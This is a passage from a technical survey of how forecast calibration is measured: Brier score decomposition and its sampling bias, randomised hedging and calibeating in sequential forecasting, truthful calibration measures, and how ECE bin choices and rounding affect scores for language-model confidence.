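$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration score}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

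A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. A constant equal to accuracy has a skill of 0, and any other constant $q$ falls below that because its Brier score is higher by $(q-a)^2$. No constant can therefore earn a positive skill score, which is exactly the protection that ECE lacks. Model A has a skill of 0.375, model B 0 and model C about 0.025. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence comes out at about 0.07 on TriviaQA and −1.3 on EntityQuestions. (These two figures are approximate, because some responses had no usable confidence.)

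The skill score still combines calibration and resolution in one number, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the model has no information. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example with six equally common kinds of event, whose probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.1. The forecaster reports the true probability for the first five but says 1 instead of 0.55 for the sixth. Resolution is 0.029 and the calibration score is 0.034, so the forecaster does slightly worse than someone who always says 0.3. Changing the forecast of 1 to 0.55 would lower the Brier score from about 0.215 to 0.181.

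A positive skill score can also make a model look better than it is, because a constant forecast is easy to beat on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert recommends a stronger reference forecast wherever simple patterns are available. Suppose an evaluator can tell easy questions from hard ones and uses the accuracy on each type as the reference. That reference scores 0.15, and model A's skill drops from 0.375 to 0 because the reference also separates easy questions from hard ones.

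### Measuring the parts on a finite test

The parts are harder to measure than the total. Suppose model B adds meaningless decimals, stating 0.6001 for the first answer, 0.6002 for the second and so on up to 0.6100. Each group then holds a single answer and has no variance, so the measured refinement score falls from 0.24 to 0, the same as for a forecaster who is never wrong. Measured resolution rises from zero to the full uncertainty.

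The Brier score hardly changes, because the stated values have hardly moved, but the formula assigns the whole score to the calibration term. Ranking models by their Brier scores is therefore safe from this trick, but ranking them by measured resolution would put model B at the top.

A milder version of the problem affects every test. In a group of $n_k$ answers, the measured variance is on average $1 - 1/n_k$ times the true variance, because the group's accuracy is estimated from the same outcomes used to measure the variance. Model A has 50 answers in each group, so its measured refinement score averages 0.147 instead of 0.15, and its calibration score averages 0.003 instead of 0. If model B spread its answers over ten nearly identical values, with ten answers each, its refinement score would average 0.216 and its calibration score 0.024.

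Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction. It estimates the bias from the data as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\,n_k>1}\frac{n_k\,a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k-1}$$

The evaluator subtracts this amount from the calibration score and adds it to the refinement score, which leaves the total unchanged. In the three-part version, resolution and uncertainty also each gain $a(1-a)/(n-1)$, because overall accuracy is an estimate too. The correction averages 0.024 when model B uses ten values, which cancels the bias. If all 100 values are different, the sum is empty and there is no correction, because the variation of outcomes within a group can't be estimated from one answer. Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can remove the bias completely.

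Siegert ran 100 simulations of the forecaster with six values, each with 250 forecasts. On average, the uncorrected calibration score was too high by 0.0032, about a tenth of its true value, and the corrected score was too low by 0.0012. The score also varied by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.012 with or without the correction, so noise is a bigger problem than bias on a test of this size.

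The bias also makes recalibration look more promising than it is. Model B with decimals has a refinement score of 0, which seems to mean that relabelling could achieve a perfect Brier score, but the labels would be useless on new questions. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) finds more generally that the parts measured on a sample overestimate what recalibration could achieve.

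Evaluators often avoid tiny groups by putting nearby confidence values into shared bins, but then the three parts may no longer add up to the Brier score. Suppose an evaluator puts all of model A's answers into one bin. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the measured calibration score and resolution are zero. The parts sum to the uncertainty, 0.24, but the actual Brier score is 0.15.

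Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the two terms that make up the difference. One adds the variance of the stated values within each bin, and the other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. For model A in a single bin, the variance and covariance are both 0.09, and $0.24 + 0.09 - 2 \times 0.09 = 0.15$. In their data set of 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, the sum of the three usual parts exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. They suggest counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to the number of bins. Siegert's subtraction method counts them as part of the calibration score instead, so two papers can report different calibration and resolution scores for the same forecasts.

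Another approach is to estimate the new labels from answers other than the ones being scored. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends either using a separate set of answers or cross-fitting, which splits the data and estimates each portion's labels from the rest. Model B would gain nothing from its decimals under this approach, because the outcome of one answer doesn't help predict the outcome of another with a slightly different decimal.

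Dimitriadis and colleagues instead require that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. Their procedure sorts the answers by confidence and pools any group that has a lower accuracy than the group below it, repeating this until the accuracies are in order. The pooled groups supply the new labels. The resulting parts are never negative and always add up to the total, for any proper scoring rule. The procedure still overfits, but far less. Model B with 100 different decimals would have a measured resolution of about 0.01 on average instead of 0.24. But a forecaster who said 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one would get no credit for sorting, even though reversing the forecasts would make them perfect.

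Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to four sets of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, over 92 days in 2016. A constant forecast equal to the share of rainy days would have had a Brier score of 0.244.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration score | Resolution | Brier score after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
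| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Reference forecast from past weather | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The ensemble has the worst Brier score, worse than the constant's, but the second-highest resolution, so better labels would move it up to second place. The statistical correction removed most of the ensemble's calibration error, but it did more than change the labels, because the corrected forecasts also had lower resolution. With only 92 days of data, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

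## Passing a calibration test over time without knowledge

In a forecasting contest, the forecaster states a probability, sees the outcome, and then makes the next forecast. This feedback makes a good calibration score much easier to get. Forecasters who always state the same confidence pass only if it is close to the base rate, but those who can see their own record can choose later forecasts to cancel earlier errors, even if they know nothing about the events.

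### No fixed rule always passes

In 1982, Dawid gave an example of a forecaster who learns the base rate from past days. If $r$ of the first $n$ days were rainy, the forecaster gives the next day a $(r+1)/(n+2)$ chance of rain, so 7 rainy days out of 10 lead to a forecast of about 0.67. If the frequency of rain settles at some value in the long run, the forecasts settle at the same value and are well calibrated.

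Dawid also considered a stricter test, in which a tester picks a set of days and compares the average forecast for those days with the share that were rainy. The tester may pick any set, as long as the choice of each day uses only information available beforehand. Forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to pass on every such set. The running-frequency forecaster fails if rainy days cluster, because it then rains more often on days after rain than the forecasts imply.

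Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no consistent forecaster can be well calibrated on every possible sequence, as Dawid had suspected. In the proof, the weather depends on the forecast. After a forecast $p$ of up to 0.5, it rains with probability $p + 0.5$, and after a higher one, with probability $1-p$. It therefore rains on 80% of days with a forecast of 0.3 and 20% of days with a forecast of 0.8, and no forecast matches how often it rains on the days it is given. In a simpler version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast then differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 0.5, so ECE with one bin per value is at least 0.5.

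Although real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, the argument shows that no rule that derives a single forecast from the past can guarantee calibration. An adversary who knows the rule can work out the next forecast in advance and choose the outcome accordingly.

### Randomised forecasts

The adversary loses this advantage if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that such a forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as desired on any sequence. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose the next outcome before seeing the random draw.

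*Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), contains a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an adversary who chooses the weather. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score. If the adversary had to announce a strategy first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could compute the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest of a fixed list of values, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, whatever a player can guarantee after hearing the opponent's random strategy, the player can also guarantee without hearing it, by using a random strategy. So some random forecasting strategy is nearly calibrated whatever the weather.

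The proof doesn't say what that strategy is. Foster and Hart (2021) give a very simple one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster uses only the values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$ and keeps a record of the error at each value, meaning the frequency of rain on days with that forecast minus the forecast itself. Each day has three steps:

1. If some value has an error of exactly zero, or is still unused, state it.
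2. Otherwise, find the lowest value with a negative error. The value just below it must have a positive error.
3. Choose between these two neighbours at random, with probabilities that make the average of their past errors zero.

Step 2 always works, because the error at 0 can't be negative and the error at 1 can't be positive. Here is an invented record after 50 days with $N = 4$:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Error |
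|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The lowest value with a negative error is 0.5, so the forecaster states 0.25 with probability $0.05/(0.05+0.15) = 0.25$ and 0.5 with probability 0.75. Suppose the draw gives 0.5 and it rains. The frequency of rain at 0.5 rises to 10/21, and the probability of stating 0.5 the next day rises to 0.86. If the draw gives 0.5 again and it rains again, the frequency is 11/22, so the error is zero and the third forecast is certain to be 0.5. After a third rainy day, the error at 0.5 is positive, and the forecaster mixes 0.5 with 0.75. ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.10 over the three days.

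To see why this works in general, let $c$ be the stated value, $e$ the past error at that value, $y$ the outcome, and $m$ the midpoint between the two neighbours. The new error $y-c$ splits into $(y-m)+(m-c)$. The product $e(y-m)$ averages zero over the draw whatever the weather, because the probabilities make $e$ average zero. The rest, $e(m-c)$, is at most $|e|/2N$, since $c$ is only half a step from the midpoint. Now take the total of all squared errors, each multiplied by the number of days at that value. One more day changes this total by

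$$2e(y-c) - e^2 + \text{a remainder that shrinks as the record grows}$$

On average, the first two terms add up to at most $2|e|/2N - e^2$, which never exceeds $(1/2N)^2$. In the long run, expected ECE is therefore at most $1/2N$. A forecaster who uses whole percentages ($N = 100$) can guarantee a long-run expected ECE of at most 0.005.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many forecasts. With eleven forecast values, the remainders allow an expected ECE of up to about 0.30 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.12 after 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary weather should give a lower ECE, but the theorem guarantees little in a contest with a few hundred questions.

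Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster looks only at past errors. They suggest that the ease of hedging may help explain why so many public forecasters are well calibrated. For example, events that the website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, across 107,962 forecasts. They don't claim that such forecasters hedge deliberately, but they propose checking whether current errors tend to offset past ones.

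### Harder tests

Dawid asked for calibration on many subsets of days. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that a randomising forecaster can pass even if the subsets include every one that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes. They also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that gives a pass or fail verdict after a finite number of days. According to the theorem, if forecasters who state the true probabilities nearly always pass such a test, someone who knows nothing can nearly always pass it too.

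A forecaster without knowledge can pass a test based on the Brier score, where lower scores are better. Someone who knows that a coin is fair says 0.5 for each toss and scores 0.25. A test that passes this forecaster must accept a score of 0.25, which anyone can get on any sequence of outcomes by always saying 0.5.

Comparing forecasters' Brier scores on the same events can still help distinguish knowledge from hedging. In an example from Foster and Hart, a first rainy day is followed by another 90% of the time, and two rainy days in a row are followed by a dry day 90% of the time. A forecaster who spots this pattern can forecast a 90% chance of rain in the first situation and 10% in the second, with an outcome variance of only 0.09 in each. The hedging procedure doesn't look for such patterns, so its Brier score will usually be worse.

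### Repairing a record

Forecasters who know the true probabilities can also improve their calibration scores by offsetting past errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-day cycle in which a fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third always rainy.

| | Day 1 (random) | Day 2 (dry) | Day 3 (rainy) |
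|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic forecaster, if day 1 was rainy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strategic forecaster, if day 1 was dry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After saying 0.5 on the first day of a cycle, the strategic forecaster says 0.5 again on a day with the opposite weather, so exactly half of its 0.5 forecasts fall on rainy days and its ECE is zero. Over 100 cycles, the number of rainy first days typically differs from 50 by about 4, which gives the honest forecaster an ECE of about 0.013. But the strategic forecaster says 0.5 on some days when the weather is certain, so its expected Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083. Dawid's stricter test would also detect the strategy, because the strategic forecasts for second days average about 0.25 even though it never rains on those days.

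Strategic forecasting can lower measured calibration error even when no outcome is certain. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) studies $T$ flips of a fair coin, using the distance to calibration defined earlier. An honest forecaster says 0.5 every time and ends up at a distance of about $\sqrt{T}$. This literature adds up errors instead of averaging them, so that total means an average of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per flip. A strategic forecaster starts with 0.5 and then states slightly biased values to offset the errors so far, which reduces the expected distance to the order of $(\log T)^{3/2}$. Haghtalab and colleagues extend this to any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, using the smooth calibration error.

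The difference is large in theory but small on realistic tests. With 10,000 flips, the honest forecaster's expected distance is about 40, or 0.004 per forecast, while $(\ln 10{,}000)^{3/2}$ is about 28 before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

### Making honesty nearly optimal

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a measure that removes most of the reward for such repairs. It includes each forecast with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on those kept, and averages the result over all possible selections, so a forecaster can't count on both an error and its repair being included. In the 100 cycles above, the total smooth calibration error is about 4 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With random selection, both have an expected error of about 2.8. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are always within a constant factor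 of the lowest achievable error.

The new measure solves the problem of dishonesty, but a forecaster who knows nothing can still do well on it. The same paper shows that such a forecaster can keep the measure's total at around $\sqrt{T}$ on any sequence of $T$ outcomes, so the average error still goes to zero as $T$ grows.

A low score on this measure also gives no guarantee to people who act on the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proposes a measure that gives one. For each cutoff, it adds up outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below the cutoff, then takes the largest total in absolute value. Cutoffs matter because users often act on them, for example by discarding answers with a confidence below 0.5. A low value limits how much any such user would have gained by ignoring the forecasts and acting on the overall frequency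 instead. If the measure is computed on a random subset of the forecasts and the events are independent, honest forecasts score within a constant factor of the best possible score.

For dependent events, Qiao and Zhao need the true probabilities to contain a little random noise. They prove that without this noise, any measure that protects users in this way and gives honest forecasts of fair coins a low error can be gamed on some sequences, where an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to $T$ while a strategic one's grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

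Exact truthfulness is impossible in this setting, although Hartline and colleagues achieved it for fixed samples. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a series of days on which rain is a coin flip, followed by equally many days of certain rain. With ten of each, the first ten days all stay dry once in 1,024 runs, leaving an honest forecaster with ten forecasts of 0.5 and no rain. If the forecaster also says 0.5 on the ten rainy days, the record looks perfect, because it rained on half the days given that forecast. A measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated records must sometimes reward such a move, but the reward can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Honest forecasts then score within some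 factor of the best possible score, and that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart argue that if anyone can achieve calibration, an expert should be able to add it without losing expertise. The hedging procedure discards whatever the expert knows. The real-time relabelling described in the previous section keeps the expert's sorting, because it only replaces each forecast with how often the event has happened when that forecast was given before. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" because it beats the original Brier score by the calibration score.

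On any sequence of $t$ forecasts that uses $K$ different values, the new Brier score exceeds the original refinement score by at most

$$K\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}$$

The bound follows from an identity for the variance. For outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in one group, with $\bar y_i$ the average of the first $i$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2$$

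The left side uses the final average, which nobody knows until the end, and the right side uses only past averages. Not knowing the final average therefore adds at most $1/i$ to the penalty for the $i$th forecast, and at most $\ln n + 1$ in total.

Model C from the 100-question example stated 0.99 on easy questions and 0.7 on hard ones, for a Brier score of 0.234. Suppose it was told after each question whether its answer was correct. Suppose also that it stated its own label only the first time each value came up, and after that stated the fraction of its earlier answers with that label that were correct. Its expected Brier score would fall to about 0.165, most of the way to the 0.15 it would get with perfect labels.

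The method needs forecast values that recur, because a new value has no past frequency. The corrected forecasts may also be miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart add a randomised version that guarantees both properties.

Three papers from 2026 extend these results. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues show that a forecaster can calibeat by running a separate copy of a standard online learning algorithm for each stated value. For yes-or-no events, they also achieve calibration without slowing the rate at which the Brier score approaches the refinement score. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, by Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, covers a broad family of proper scoring rules. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are calibrated under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating under the Brier score doesn't always carry over to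 other rules, but the past-frequency method works for all rules whose penalties change gradually with the forecast.

### Feedback and language models

Dawid points out that a weather forecaster doesn't issue a whole year's forecasts at once on 31 December. Most tests of language models come closer to requiring this, because the model answers a fixed set of questions, often each in a separate conversation, and never learns which answers were correct. It therefore can't use its record to hedge, offset earlier miscalibration or calibeat itself. Without information about individual answers, it can get a low ECE only by stating the same confidence every time, close to its overall accuracy.

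The lack of feedback also changes what a bad result means. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that consistent forecasters who learn every outcome before the next forecast always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, they expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. A model's answers can't be treated as independent if it might be overconfident about a whole subject, because one error makes others more likely.

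The sequential results apply when a language model forecasts real events and receives the outcomes as they come in. A short program could do the hedging for the model by keeping the record and replacing its stated values. A low ECE in a long-running contest is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, and organisers should compare Brier scores on the same events.

Developers can use calibeating to correct an overconfident model in use with little computation, provided that someone grades its answers promptly. But it adapts slowly if the questions change. Suppose a model gives the same confidence to 100 easy questions and gets 73 right, then to 100 hard ones and gets 7 right. Its overall accuracy at that confidence is now 0.4, still far above its accuracy of 0.07 on the hard questions.

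## Rounded confidence and the choice of bins

Language models mostly state round percentages, as the next section shows, and evaluators round further by grouping nearby values into bins. Coarser numbers tend to get better ECE scores even when they carry less information, and the same answers can get different scores depending on where the bins begin and end.

### Sampling error and the number of bins

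The accuracy in a bin is only an estimate, and it is noisier when the bin holds fewer answers. If $n$ answers spread evenly over $m$ bins, each bin holds $n/m$ of them. For an honest model, the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin is then pure chance, and the gaps average out to

$$\text{expected ECE} \approx 0.8\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical standard deviation of one outcome around the stated confidence, and 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average absolute error. A model that repeats one value fills only one bin, so its error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain why binned ECE can favour the less informative of two models.

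Suppose 1,000 questions have true probabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and ECE is computed with ten bins of equal width. An honest model has an $s$ of about 0.39 and an expected ECE of about 0.03. A model that always states 0.5 has a higher $s$, 0.5, but its expected ECE is only about 0.013 because it uses only one bin. If the true probabilities are spaced exactly evenly, that falls to 0.010. A third model, which rounds each true probability to the nearest of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, has an expected ECE between those of the other two.

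| Model states | Expected ECE, ten bins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The true probability | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| The nearest of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 | 0.018 | 0.176 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.250 |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. More bins widen the gap in ECE. The honest model's expected ECE rises from about 0.02 with 5 bins to 0.04 with 20, 0.10 with 100 and 0.33 if every answer has its own bin, while the constant model's stays at 0.013.

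*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 candidates for pope. One forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Another gives every candidate 1%. The second forecaster has an ECE of zero, because exactly one candidate in 100 wins. The first has an ECE of about 0.01 with one bin per value, because one front-runner in five won instead of one in ten, and none of the other candidates did. But the first forecaster knew more, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

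*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a similar result with real models. On the 842 questions where all three of its confidence signals were available, the models were right 28% of the time. After recalibration, stated confidence clustered near that rate and stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of ten test settings. The consensus signal had a worse ECE than stated confidence, at 0.068 with ten bins, but the best Brier score of the three signals, at 0.147.

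### Errors that cancel within a bin

Using fewer bins reduces sampling error but can conceal real miscalibration. Suppose a model states 0.90 for 100 answers, all of them correct, and 0.95 for another 100, of which 85 are correct. If both values fall into one bin, its average confidence is 0.925 and its accuracy is 185/200, also 0.925, so ECE is zero. In separate bins, the model is underconfident by 0.10 in the first and overconfident by 0.10 in the second, so ECE is 0.10. These confidence values are also worse for finding errors than a constant, which would have an AUROC of 0.5. All 15 wrong answers have the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 0.23.

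With unlimited data, merging bins can therefore only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. Sampling error raises the estimate when data is limited, so the result may be too high or too low. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the net effect by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias and use them to find a best number of bins.

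The choice of bins matters much less if a model is overconfident everywhere, like model C, because no errors cancel. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) compared equal-width bins with bins that adapt to the data in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*. They tested seven overconfident models, using the probabilities the models gave to answer options. The two versions of ECE never differed by more than 0.002, although ECE ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 before any intervention. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of a Llama 3 model on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% as the number of bins varied from 10 to 25.

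The number of bins has a proportionally larger effect on ECE when the calibration error is small. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE for a decision model called Laya with 5 to 20 equal-width bins. ECE for the original confidence scores went from 0.133 to 0.156, a 17% rise. After temperature scaling had removed much of the miscalibration, it went from 0.065 to 0.090, a 38% rise. The three methods compared ranked in the same order throughout, but a later section describes rankings that flip with the number of bins.

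### Values on bin edges

With ten equal-width bins, every multiple of 10% lies on the edge of a bin. These are some of the values models state most often, so the evaluator needs a rule for which bin they go in. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts an edge value in the lower bin, so 0.90 joins 0.85 while 0.95 goes in the top bin. Under the opposite rule, 0.90 and 0.95 share the top bin. For the 200 answers above, the choice of rule alone moves ECE from 0.10 to zero.

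| Equal-width bins | ECE, edge values go down | ECE, edge values go up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ends of the scale need their own rule. The formula in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* leaves a confidence of exactly 0 without a bin, while Lu and colleagues assign it to the first one. Computer arithmetic can also put a value in the wrong bin. In Python, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program that calculates bin edges this way may put a confidence of 0.3 in the lower bin even if edge values were meant to go in the upper one.

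Fifteen bins avoid most of these edges but group round values unevenly, with 0.95 and 1 together in the top bin and 0.90 alone in the next. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) used different numbers of bins to score the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidence on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Their text gives the difference between 10 and 20 bins as about 13%, but the figures in their table make it 24%.

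### Equal-width, equal-count and smoothed estimates

Equal-width bins keep identical values together, which suits a model that states only a few distinct confidence values. But most bins are then nearly empty, while one or two hold almost all the answers. Terranova and colleagues found sharp jumps at low confidence in their reliability diagrams, which they attribute largely to bins containing very few answers.

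Sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into equal-count bins avoids this. Roelofs and colleagues found these bins less biased than equal-width bins, but they simulated classifiers whose confidence varies continuously. If a language model gives 40% of its answers a confidence of 0.95, ten equal-count bins must split those answers among at least four bins, and which answer goes in which bin depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the data file.

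Splitting ties across bins removes the advantage of always giving the same confidence. In the example with 1,000 questions, the answers of a model that always gives 0.5 are now split into ten bins of 100, and its expected ECE rises from 0.013 to 0.040, above the honest model's 0.031. But the score then depends on the order of the questions in the file. Suppose an evaluator splits model B's 100 identical values into two equal-count bins. If the file lists the 50 easy questions first, the gap in each bin is 0.3, so ECE is also 0.3. If the questions are in random order, ECE averages about 0.05.

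The two methods can give quite different scores for the same model. In Dai and Wang's data, using ten bins, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins. For Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. One likely reason is that equal-count bins pool the rare low confidence values, so their errors can cancel.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two refinements. One subtracts an estimate of the sampling error from each bin, as Ferro and Fricker's correction does for the Brier score. The other increases the number of equal-count bins one at a time and stops just before accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. They used versions of ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, then compared the choices with those based on a more careful estimate of the true error. Choices based on the second refinement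 matched for seven classifiers, and those based on ordinary ECE matched for three. But the second refinement isn't designed for confidence values that repeat. Bins with the same confidence differ in accuracy only by chance, so accuracy would soon fall between two of them and the procedure would tend to stop after a few bins.

Smoothed estimates don't use bins. They compare confidence with accuracy in a sliding window that gives nearby answers more weight than distant ones, so no value can move abruptly from one group to another. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report one such measure, SmoothECE, alongside the usual ten-bin version. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses SmoothECE as its only version of ECE, partly because it has no settings for the evaluator to choose.

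SmoothECE sets the width of its smoothing window equal to the error it measures. For the 200 answers at 0.90 and 0.95, the width and the error are both about 0.04, so only part of the error still cancels. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, it gets the same score with smoothing as it would in a single bin.

For a model that uses a few round numbers many times each, the simplest solution is probably to give each distinct value its own bin and correct for sampling error. The score then doesn't depend on where bin edges fall, and overconfidence at one value can't cancel underconfidence at another in the same bin. Estimates for values that appear only a handful of times remain noisy, and a model can still score well by giving every answer the same confidence, close to its overall accuracy.

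### What rounding costs

The Brier score gives a cleaner measure of what rounding loses, since it uses no bins and each misstated probability adds the square of its error to the expected score. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a value by at most 0.05 and so adds at most 0.0025. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the average cost is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{12} \approx 0.0008$$

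The penalty for rounding grows with the square of the step. It averages 0.0002 for steps of 0.05 and 0.0033 for steps of 0.2. Model B's failure to separate easy questions from hard ones carries a penalty of 0.09, about a hundred times that of rounding to tenths.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects that rounding percentages to tenths loses half the information. It does about halve the bits needed to record a percentage, since it leaves 11 possible values instead of 101. But the second digit is worth much less than the first, because it changes the forecast much less. Lewis's more serious worry is that rounding errors carry forward when someone multiplies several estimates. A single 4% rounded to zero makes the whole product zero.

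The 0.0008 that rounding to tenths adds to the Brier score on average is small compared with the gain from training a language-model forecaster, but it could matter when comparing two good forecasters with similar scores. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on news events and tested it on 965 others. Training with the Brier score as the reward improved the model's Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1648, a gain about 25 times the average effect of rounding. Training with the log score as the reward brought it to 0.1653. The two trained versions differ by 0.0005, which is less than the average effect of rounding.

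Asking a model to round less doesn't necessarily help, because a model with no finer estimate can only add meaningless digits. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried a prompt that warned four models from 2024 against favouring round numbers. The models' Brier scores got worse by 0.011 on average, though this could easily be chance given the 37 prompts tested.

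Dai and Wang asked seven models for whole-number confidence ratings on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100. They used meta-d′, a statistic from psychology, to measure how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale and worst on 0–5. The models produced new ratings for each scale, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, but it suggests that steps of 5% lose no information these models could otherwise express, while steps of 20% lose some.

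### Rounding by human forecasters

The largest body of evidence on rounding comes from people. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made about 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers often rounded their forecasts on their own. Almost half were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were odd multiples of 5%.

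Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. They rounded forecasts on a bin edge up or down at random. The table gives the average increase in Brier score per question for all participants and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% each year.

| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
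|---|---|---|
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 equal bins | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 equal bins | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases are so large partly because their scores were already very good. A forecast of 0.99 for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding it to 0.929, the middle of the top bin of seven, raises the score to 0.0051, a fiftyfold increase but a difference of only 0.005. The median increase for superforecasters with seven bins was 10%.

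Most of the loss came from the ends of the scale. With seven bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by 86% on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, but only by 1.8% for those around 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme values improved the median Brier score by 0.5%. Many of them were probably overconfident, and moving a forecast from 100% to 93% corrects some of that, so rounding worsens scores most when the original forecasts were good.

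*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier work which found that superforecasters were the most likely to state probabilities in single percentage points. It cautions, however, that finer detail doesn't automatically improve the Brier score.

### Near 0 and 1

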